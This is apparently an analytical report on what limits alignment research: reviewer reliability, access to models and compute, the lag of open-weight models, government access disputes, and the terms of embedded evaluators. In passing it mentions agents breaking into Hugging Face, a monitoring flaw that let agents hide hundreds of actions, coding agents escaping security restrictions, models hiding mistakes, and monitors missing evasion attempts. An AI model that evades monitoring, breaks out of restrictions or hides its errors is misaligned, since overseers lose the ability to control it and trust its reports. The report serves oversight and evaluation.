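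Two proposed exercises would measure how well checking works. In the first, researchers use tasks that experts can judge and novices cannot, and see whether a given procedure brings the novices closer to the experts' answers. In the second, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The second team's success rate would measure how reliably checking catches errors, which reviewers now mostly estimate by feel, but it would only cover the kinds of error that the first team thought of planting.

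Carlsmith is more hopeful about the overall outcome, partly because agents could run many such experiments. Testing whether debate helps novices is ordinary empirical work, which he expects agents to do well and people to be able to check. Companies also want AI to work in medicine, product design and other fields with similar evaluation problems, so alignment researchers won't have to solve them alone. He adds that a developer can try again if a flawed result spoils a training run, but may not be able to after a flawed safety assessment.

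### Scarce and still not good enough

Much of the evidence suggests that experts are scarce and also can't reliably tell sound research from flawed research. If the shortage were the only problem, the remedy would be to train or hire more experts and to save their time with monitors and short papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. NeurIPS reviewers have a few hours and often limited expertise, so specialists with more time should do better. But the specialist safety researchers who rated proposals for the TASTE benchmark agreed only 53% of the time on a first reading.

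Averaging over more reviewers helps with this kind of disagreement, but not with errors that the reviewers share. If every reviewer accepts the assumption behind the ten studies, a hundred reviewers will approve them as readily as two would, and the chance that the model schemes is still 17%.

So if reviewers' time limits how many studies a laboratory can approve, the laboratory could hire more reviewers and clear the backlog without making its safety assessment any more accurate. It might even be worse off, because more approved studies would look like stronger evidence. Accuracy would improve more if the laboratory used reviewers who don't share its assumptions, who may be easier to find outside it, or asked its existing reviewers to spend less time on individual papers and more on what the papers have in common. In the ten-study example, work that cut the chance of the shared assumption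 being false from 20% to 5% would reduce the chance of scheming from 17% to about 5%, without anyone running or reading another study.

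## Which models and how much compute safety research needs

An outside reviewer may doubt a laboratory's assumption that a model cannot tell when someone is testing it. Checking that assumption requires experiments with models. Safety researchers use models both as the subject of their research and as the basis for agents that do the research.

These uses require different kinds of access. An agent only has to exchange text with people and programs, so anyone who can pay can rent one. Studying a model may require examining its internals, retraining it or watching how people use it, and only the developer can allow that unless the weights are public. For example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. An outside group could have rented Sonnet 5 but could not have obtained the checkpoint.

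### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What a researcher can do | Alignment work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts, read replies, run agents | Testing released models for known faults; using agents as research staff |
| Open weights | Read and change the model's internals, retrain it | Searching for repairs; interpretability; building deliberately misaligned models to test detection methods |
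| Restricted release | Query a model that the general public cannot use | Testing dangerous abilities and safeguards before a wider release |
| Internal checkpoints | Compare or retrain versions saved during training | Finding when a fault appears; repairing it before release |
| Control of training | Change the data, rewards or order of training at full scale | Finding out whether a method works in production |
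| Internal usage logs | Read records of how people and agents use a model | Noticing new faults; comparing test results with real behaviour |

Having one of these kinds of access doesn't guarantee having the others. A tester with a restricted release may be able to query one of the most capable models but not inspect its internals, while a student with a small open-weight model can read every parameter. Some checkpoints are also available from outside the frontier developers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with their training data, so anyone can study when a fault appears during those models' training.

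Some developers also let customers upload examples and train a closed model on them, which gives more control than a public interface but less than open weights. The August sycophancy searches give a rough idea of how much this restriction matters, since agents limited to imitation training did far worse than unrestricted ones. The winning unrestricted method altered the model's internal activations to push it away from sycophancy, then trained the original model to match the altered one, which customers can't do by uploading examples. Across all ten faults, about a quarter of the agents' methods steered the model's activations in some way. The comparison covers only one fault in one small model, but it suggests that a group without access to the weights loses some of the better methods.

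### What a research budget buys

A search for a single repair is cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. Giving each agent its own H200 for that time would add $720, assuming a rental price of $3 an hour, for a total of about $1,700 plus the cost of scoring. A group can also build on existing software, since Wen and colleagues have published the sandbox, datasets and baselines from their weak-to-strong experiment.

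Costs rise quickly with model size. For the runs that repaired ten faults at once, Chen and colleagues gave each of twelve agents eight H100 chips for seven days, or about 16,000 chip-hours per run (12 × 8 × 168). At the same assumed price per chip-hour, the chips would cost $48,000. The agents would cost another $8,000 if they cost as much per hour as in the main experiments. Scoring is no longer a minor expense at this scale. Each submitted checkpoint went through 548 audit conversations, and the agents on the 32-billion-parameter model submitted 341 checkpoints, for a total of about 187,000 conversations. At an assumed ten cents each, these would cost another $19,000.

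An outside group with a $50,000 grant could therefore pay for about thirty of the small searches, or slightly less than one of the large runs. Each large run used 96 chips for a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, so that figure is only a lower limit on the compute a frontier developer can devote to a question it considers urgent.

However, the early part of a long run is much better value. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 21.6 at the end of the week, so a seventh of the computing produced 79% of the final score. On the 72-billion-parameter model, one day produced 52% of the final score. A group that can afford only $8,000 of computing would still get a useful result on a model ten times the size of those in the main experiments.

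A small compute budget also affects which methods agents try. In the main August experiments, 56% of methods used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and 28% used preference optimization. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, was rare because half an hour on one chip leaves little time for it. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily, so searches this small provide little evidence about an important part of their training.

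Some faults may be too expensive for outsiders to study. Suppose a fault shows up only after an agent has worked for a day, and measuring it takes 200 such runs, about the average size of an August benchmark. One measurement would take 4,800 agent-hours and cost $19,200 at the August price. Measuring 150 methods that way would cost about $2.9 million.

### Repairing a checkpoint of a frontier model

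In the small experiment on the Claude checkpoint, Sonnet 5 was the researcher and a slightly stronger model, an Opus 4.8 checkpoint, was the model to be aligned. Developers may soon rely on a similar arrangement, using today's model to align its successor. Chen and colleagues compared the two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint scores 158.

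The checkpoint had had some initial training on alignment-relevant examples, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep each attempt quick, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent training methods. They scored each attempt with an audit covering all ten faults and checked for mostly the same side effects as in the larger open-weight runs.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution scored 65% on the audit, and the released Opus 4.8, with all of its alignment training, scored 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. In contrast, the developers of open-weight models used roughly 300,000 preference comparisons for Tülu 3 and 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat.

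The result is impressive, but the seven-point difference probably understates what production training adds. Sonnet 5's figure is the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit it was trying to pass, whereas Anthropic had to train Opus 4.8 for many purposes that the audit doesn't cover. The 65% also includes whatever the checkpoint's earlier training achieved. The comparison of data volumes has a similar problem, because the Tülu and Llama data taught general helpfulness as well as safety.

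Sonnet 5 only wrote training data in this experiment, so a developer could let outsiders run it by accepting their datasets and returning audit scores, without sharing any weights. The developer would still have to pay to train a frontier model fifty times, and trust that nobody was using the service to learn how to make the model worse.

An outside group could also reproduce part of the set-up with older models. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 on its index and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, so an agent built on GPT-5 could try to repair a model slightly stronger than itself. Because Kimi K2.6 has already finished its training, the group would learn whether a weaker agent can repair a stronger model, but not whether it can replace the alignment training that a developer would normally do.

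### From small models to large ones

Outside research mostly uses small models, so its value to frontier developers depends on whether the results carry over to larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by rerunning the best repair for each fault on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains persisted on the held-out tests, and the audit results were consistent with this.

That is reassuring, but the experiment spanned only a factor of 4.7, a little over two doublings. Going from 7 billion parameters to Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion, takes more than seven doublings. The repair may well work across that larger range, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

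The one attempt to carry a method to production was disappointing. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 on the weak-to-strong problem and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The task was to predict which of two chat replies is more helpful. Their best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

The method corrects the weak teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. It asks the strong model which reply is better, estimates how reliable the teacher is, and applies Bayes' rule:

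odds that A is better = (teacher's odds of being right) × (strong model's odds for A)

Suppose the teacher has picked A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26. That gives A only a 21% chance, so the method switches the label to B. If the strong model gives B just a 55% chance, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.45/0.55), or about 1.9, and the method keeps the teacher's label. When the strong model has only weak preferences, the method changes almost none of the labels.

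Wen and colleagues think the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels on the production data. They suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, because they made the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. So the idea may still work at production scale, and we can't tell from one failed transfer how often methods fail to transfer.

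The production trial can't show that model size was the problem, because it changed the model, the data and the training system all at once. The August repairs used somewhat larger models and kept the same tests. An outside group could separate some of these causes by running the method on open-weight models of 4, 30 and 200 billion parameters with the original data, then switching to harder comparisons and measuring how strong the models' preferences are. Only testing the method in the production training system requires a developer.

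Testing on small models can also make good ideas look bad, and this error is easier to overlook. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. If a laboratory tries only the ideas that succeed on small models at full scale, it will never find out which of the rejected ideas would have worked there.

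### How far open-weight models trail

Much of the work in the table's second row is impossible on the best closed models, so outsiders do it on open-weight models, which lag behind. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. For each day, it measured how long ago the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When it instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the leading model's, the average lag was six months.

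The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. And leading developers don't always release their most capable models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a more recent and slightly lower figure, based on a different index. As of 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A group that has to avoid Chinese models, as some government bodies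 might, would therefore be about six months behind the frontier.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven months behind on longer ones. If the lag also grows with task length in other skills, it will be worst for studying how agents behave over long periods, where Chen and colleagues expect to find some of the harder faults.

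The gap may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips in Asia, and that American companies are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. It estimates a nine-month gap if this continues, though that is a guess about the future.

Most outside researchers choose to work with models that lag much further behind than any of these figures. Epoch AI scores Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model Chen and colleagues used to study deception, at 119.5. That is 32 points below Kimi K2.6, or four times the average gap between open and closed models. Better models were free to download, but the researchers wanted ones they could retrain in half an hour.

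Free weights can still be costly to use. At two bytes per parameter, Amazon Ergo takes up 2.2 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires sixteen H200s. Retraining every parameter in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which requires around 125 H200s. Researchers need far fewer if they freeze the model and train a small add-on, as the winning repair for deception did. But for a university group that wants to experiment on the best open-weight model, getting enough chips is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the three months.

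### When a few months matter

The lag seems harmless for research on well-known faults. Models of 2 billion parameters already flatter users and accept false premises, so an experimenter studying the causes gains little from a model released last week. Work on interpretability tools or better benchmark design also gains little from the newest models.

Delay matters more for faults that first appear in frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and outsiders could download a model of similar ability on 4 November. A four-month project that began that day would finish in March 2027, six months after Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic had already released a stronger model by early December. The project might still help with later models, but it would come too late to affect how Anthropic trained or released Fable 5.1.

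The lag also matters a good deal for research on defences. A monitor that catches every evasion attempt by an older model may still miss attempts by a model 8 points higher on the index. The result depends directly on how capable the attacker is, so testing with a model a few months out of date makes the monitor look safer than it is.

These indices measure models' ability, not their similarity. Kimi K3.1 Pro may score as well as Fable 5.1, but a different company trained it on different data with different rewards. If a quirk in Anthropic's training taught Fable 5.1 to hide obstacles from its users, Kimi may never do the same, so outsiders can't count on being able to study the fault by waiting for an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight research can help assessors decide what to look for, but to judge a particular model's overall safety, they still have to examine that model.

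Outsiders can repeat a study on several generations of open-weight models to get some warning of whether the lag matters for a given question. If a repair closes 60% of the gap on each of three successive generations, it will probably work on a model four months newer. If it instead closes 60%, then 40%, then 20%, a developer would be unwise to rely on it, and the outside group can learn this without access to frontier models. The trend may not predict a sudden change, such as a new model learning to recognise the test.

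## Who is given access, and on what terms

Outsiders can do much safety research on open-weight models without anyone's permission. The rest requires a developer's permission and, at times in 2026, required the US government's as well. A researcher's citizenship or contract often mattered more than how far away they lived.

### The nationality ban of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

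RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the government acted. The government was therefore withdrawing a model that people already used. NDTV Profit's later description, that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, is roughly right but omits this.

The ban was also short. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of US companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the directive, and by 1 July the public could use Fable 5 worldwide again. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic and the government were still working out how to include them.

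The government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

For those 18 days, the directive restricted access by citizenship, so it applied to a Canadian working in Anthropic's office but not to an American in London. Anyone using Fable 5 as a research agent had to stop or switch models partway through, which makes results from before and after hard to compare. This was probably only a nuisance for most researchers abroad, since they could still use Anthropic's older models and every open-weight model.

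Government institutes had more to lose. The UK's AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its foreign staff then could not use the model. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked the US government to share relevant information before taking similar action again. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

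### The dispute over Britain's access

In April, AISI evaluated the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched a later model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model before release, though it had given access to comparable US organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

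There is good evidence that AISI was excluded, but the reason is much less certain. AISI wrote in a September letter, which The Indian Express cites, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave no explanation. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the FT's story, says nobody had confirmed this. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so it had not lost access to all new models.

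A broader restriction was reported after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company replied to Kelly before publication. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the request as the policy for every new frontier model. This is fairly strong evidence that some such policy existed, but the testing of Astra suggests that it required US authorities to test first and did not completely ban AISI from testing before release.

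On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, Straits Times, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

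The British government has confirmed that AISI has access to new models, but ministers never confirmed that it had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. The one model Narayan named came from Google, whereas Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan, when asked whether the access would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own. NDTV Profit calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, so lack of money or expertise can't explain what happened in September. In July, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* had already cited the June ban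 as a sign of how quickly decisions made abroad can change what Britain can use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, but on quite different terms.

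Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may otherwise share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

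METR can publish its assessment of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

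So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's scheme has two lower tiers. In the lowest, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and will not need approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

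| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
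| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

This access lets outsiders study things they otherwise could not. METR can sample checkpoints from a frontier training run and choose its own priorities within that run. But the outsiders still have much less access than employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of them seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

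Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible in that employees can be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what Apollo can report about events that left no written record.

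OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which people usually expect an embedded evaluator to do. This gap seems more serious than the short terms, which OpenAI could extend.

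No law obliged either company to sign, so either could decline to renew.

### Investigations and remote evaluations

Before these agreements, outside evaluators mostly worked on single assignments and negotiated the terms of each separately. Some could work remotely. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software query the model. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published summary.

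For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received even more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, again with raw reasoning. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Outside researchers have had to go to the company to investigate an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes a similar statement about redactions.

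A second visit had stricter conditions. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact.

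In this case the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. When evaluators can report that a company removed the evidence for one of their claims, readers know to treat that claim with caution. Without that disclosure, readers cannot distinguish a summary with its worst finding removed from a summary of a system with no serious flaws.

### Fellowships, grants and trusted access

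Anthropic's fellows programme, which produced the TASTE benchmark and the August study of automated repairs, is closer to temporary employment than to outside evaluation. The company chooses the fellows, and its staff work with them. One fellow and two Anthropic staff members wrote the TASTE paper.

Fellows have mostly worked on open-weight models, apart from the Claude checkpoint in the August study. They can publish their work. Baig and colleagues share TASTE with safety researchers who fill out a request form. Anthropic decides who gets a place and what internal material they see, but it can't take back an open-weight model that a fellow has downloaded, so work on that model can continue anywhere after the fellowship ends.

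Grants and public computing schemes offer more limited access because they provide only what is for sale. A grant can pay for rented chips and ordinary use of a commercial model, and the researcher can do the work at home and publish it, subject to any conditions the funder sets. But even a funder with a large budget can't supply a closed model's checkpoints or its developer's usage logs. METR's *Updates* records that the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, yet OpenAI agreed only to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

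Trusted-access programmes give selected organisations a model that the public can't use. Project Glasswing, for example, lets companies and agencies use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They can use it outside Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic or the US government can cut off their access, as happened in June.

These programmes help defenders more than they help alignment researchers. RUSI finds no shared industry standards for access or disclosure, and some security researchers don't know how far they may probe the models they receive. A researcher who wants to publish on how such a model behaves would first have to agree terms with the developer.

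### Security, trade secrets and independence

The developers have some good reasons for caution. Anthropic says that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors and that details of its training and computing are commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it tries to share even this when the stakes justify it. Attackers also target outside organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

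But outside scrutiny finds real problems. During the three-week visit, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. On security grounds alone, letting the researchers in was a good decision.

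Security is a good reason to require company laptops and supervised rooms, and to leave details of an attack out of a public report. It is a much weaker reason to limit which employees an evaluator may talk to, because an evaluator who can already read source code is unlikely to learn anything more dangerous from a conversation.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same fact may be valuable to a rival and important for judging risk. For example, how a company rewards its models during training might explain why one of them learned to hide its mistakes. It is a reasonable compromise to let evaluators see such details but publish only their conclusions, as long as they can also say what they had to leave out.

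Better terms would not make evaluators fully independent, because the companies would still choose who gets access. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but METR's *Featured Research* says that developers provide access and free tokens for using their models. An organisation that relies on such access has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. METR's published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it, but readers can't tell which questions an evaluator decided not to press.

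A regulator that appointed the evaluators would remove much of this pressure. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate general-purpose models, and it can bring in independent experts to carry out the evaluations. RUSI contrasts these published powers with a US order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary government preview of new models. The threshold for deciding which models the preview covers is classified. But RUSI also reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that its developer had blocked in the EU, even if someone used that model to attack European systems.

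## How judgment, models and compute combine

How people and access combine determines whether METR's six evaluators at Anthropic would learn more from a seventh colleague or from deeper access. Economists describe this kind of relationship with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Such a formula shows which facts would settle what limits alignment research, but it can't settle the question by itself.

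### Stages in sequence

The simplest version treats a project as a series of stages. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 on judgment (choosing the question, deciding what to believe) and 80 on work that agents could do. If agents do that work ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28. With j for the share of time spent on judgment and s for the speed-up of everything else:

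speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j) / s) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

Even if agents took no time, the 20 days of judgment would remain, so the project can't run more than five times faster.

As agents get faster, the main constraint shifts from routine work to judgment. At the start, doubling the speed of the routine work would save 40 days, while halving the time spent on judgment would save only 10. Once the project is down to 28 days, doubling the agents' speed again would save 4 days, while halving the judgment time would still save 10. The shift happens when agents are four times as fast as people, because routine work and judgment then take 20 days each.

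This formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but people change what they do when some of that work becomes easier. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, it asked how much more value they were creating instead of how much time they were saving. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard for some data that would have taken too long to build by hand.

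In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) tried a formula that allows for this. It raises the amounts of code and other work each to the power of its share of a researcher's time, then multiplies the results. For the 100-day project, that gives a speed-up of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and the formula puts no upper limit on the speed-up. The same agents make research 3.6 times faster if each project needs its full 20 days of judgment, and 6.3 times faster if the team can partly make up for less judgment by running more experiments.

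### Whether the inputs replace or complete each other

Both results are special cases of a formula with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

- Y is research output.
- H is the amount of human judgment.
- K is the amount of models and compute.
- a is the weight on judgment, between 0 and 1.
- r sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes H^a × K^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form, which METR's note uses. The sequential formula is the case where r = −1, with H and K as the speeds of the two parts of the work.

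For example, a team might have equal weights (a = 0.5), one unit of judgment and ten units of models and compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, its output is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or 1.82. Doubling judgment raises output by 83%, to 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/10), or 3.33. Doubling models and compute raises it to only 1.90.

| Elasticity | Output | Gain from doubling H | Gain from doubling K | Limit on output as K grows |
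|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 83% | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 41% | 41% | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 21% | 73% | None |

So the same team should look for another good researcher if the inputs are complements, and for more compute if they are substitutes. The gap between the two cases widens as compute becomes more plentiful. If K rises from 10 to 100, the gain from doubling judgment rises from 83% to 98% at an elasticity of 0.5, but falls from 21% to 8% at an elasticity of 2. Better and cheaper models therefore make human judgment more valuable if the inputs are complements and less valuable if they are substitutes.

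The answer also depends on how much judgment and compute a group already has. For an experienced group with ten units of judgment and one of compute, the table's gains for judgment and compute are swapped. At an elasticity of 0.5, that group would gain 83% from doubling its compute, while a company with the opposite mix would gain almost nothing from doing the same.

These percentages don't account for cost. Doubling K takes ten more units here, while doubling H takes one. Even at an elasticity of 2, one more unit of K adds only about 8%, compared with 21% for one more unit of H. A funder would need to know what each unit costs before using the table to decide what to fund.

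### Estimates from AI companies

Most work on these elasticities comes from a debate about whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips. In that debate, cognitive labour grows as AI systems join or replace human researchers, while compute stays fixed. The formula is the same, but the worry is that compute will be the bottleneck.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital in other parts of the economy. One study of American manufacturing estimated this elasticity of substitution at 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers were added. Across the range of economists' estimates, the limit runs from about 2 to 100 times the current speed.

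Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, but the debate is about changes of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms also find new ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Forethought's preferred range for r is −0.2 to 0, an elasticity of 0.83 to 1, which would put the limit at 32 times or more. These are sensible reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but Forethought's preferred range is mostly informed opinion.

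Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first direct estimate for AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

ln(compute / staff) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 41% more compute per employee at an elasticity of 0.5, and four times as much at an elasticity of 2.

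This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. But a fixed amount of compute supports fewer large experiments as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at near the scale of its largest models. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

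The estimates differ so much because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute over the period. That shift suggests that staff and compute are substitutes if companies were buying raw compute, which was getting cheaper, but complements if they were buying frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive.

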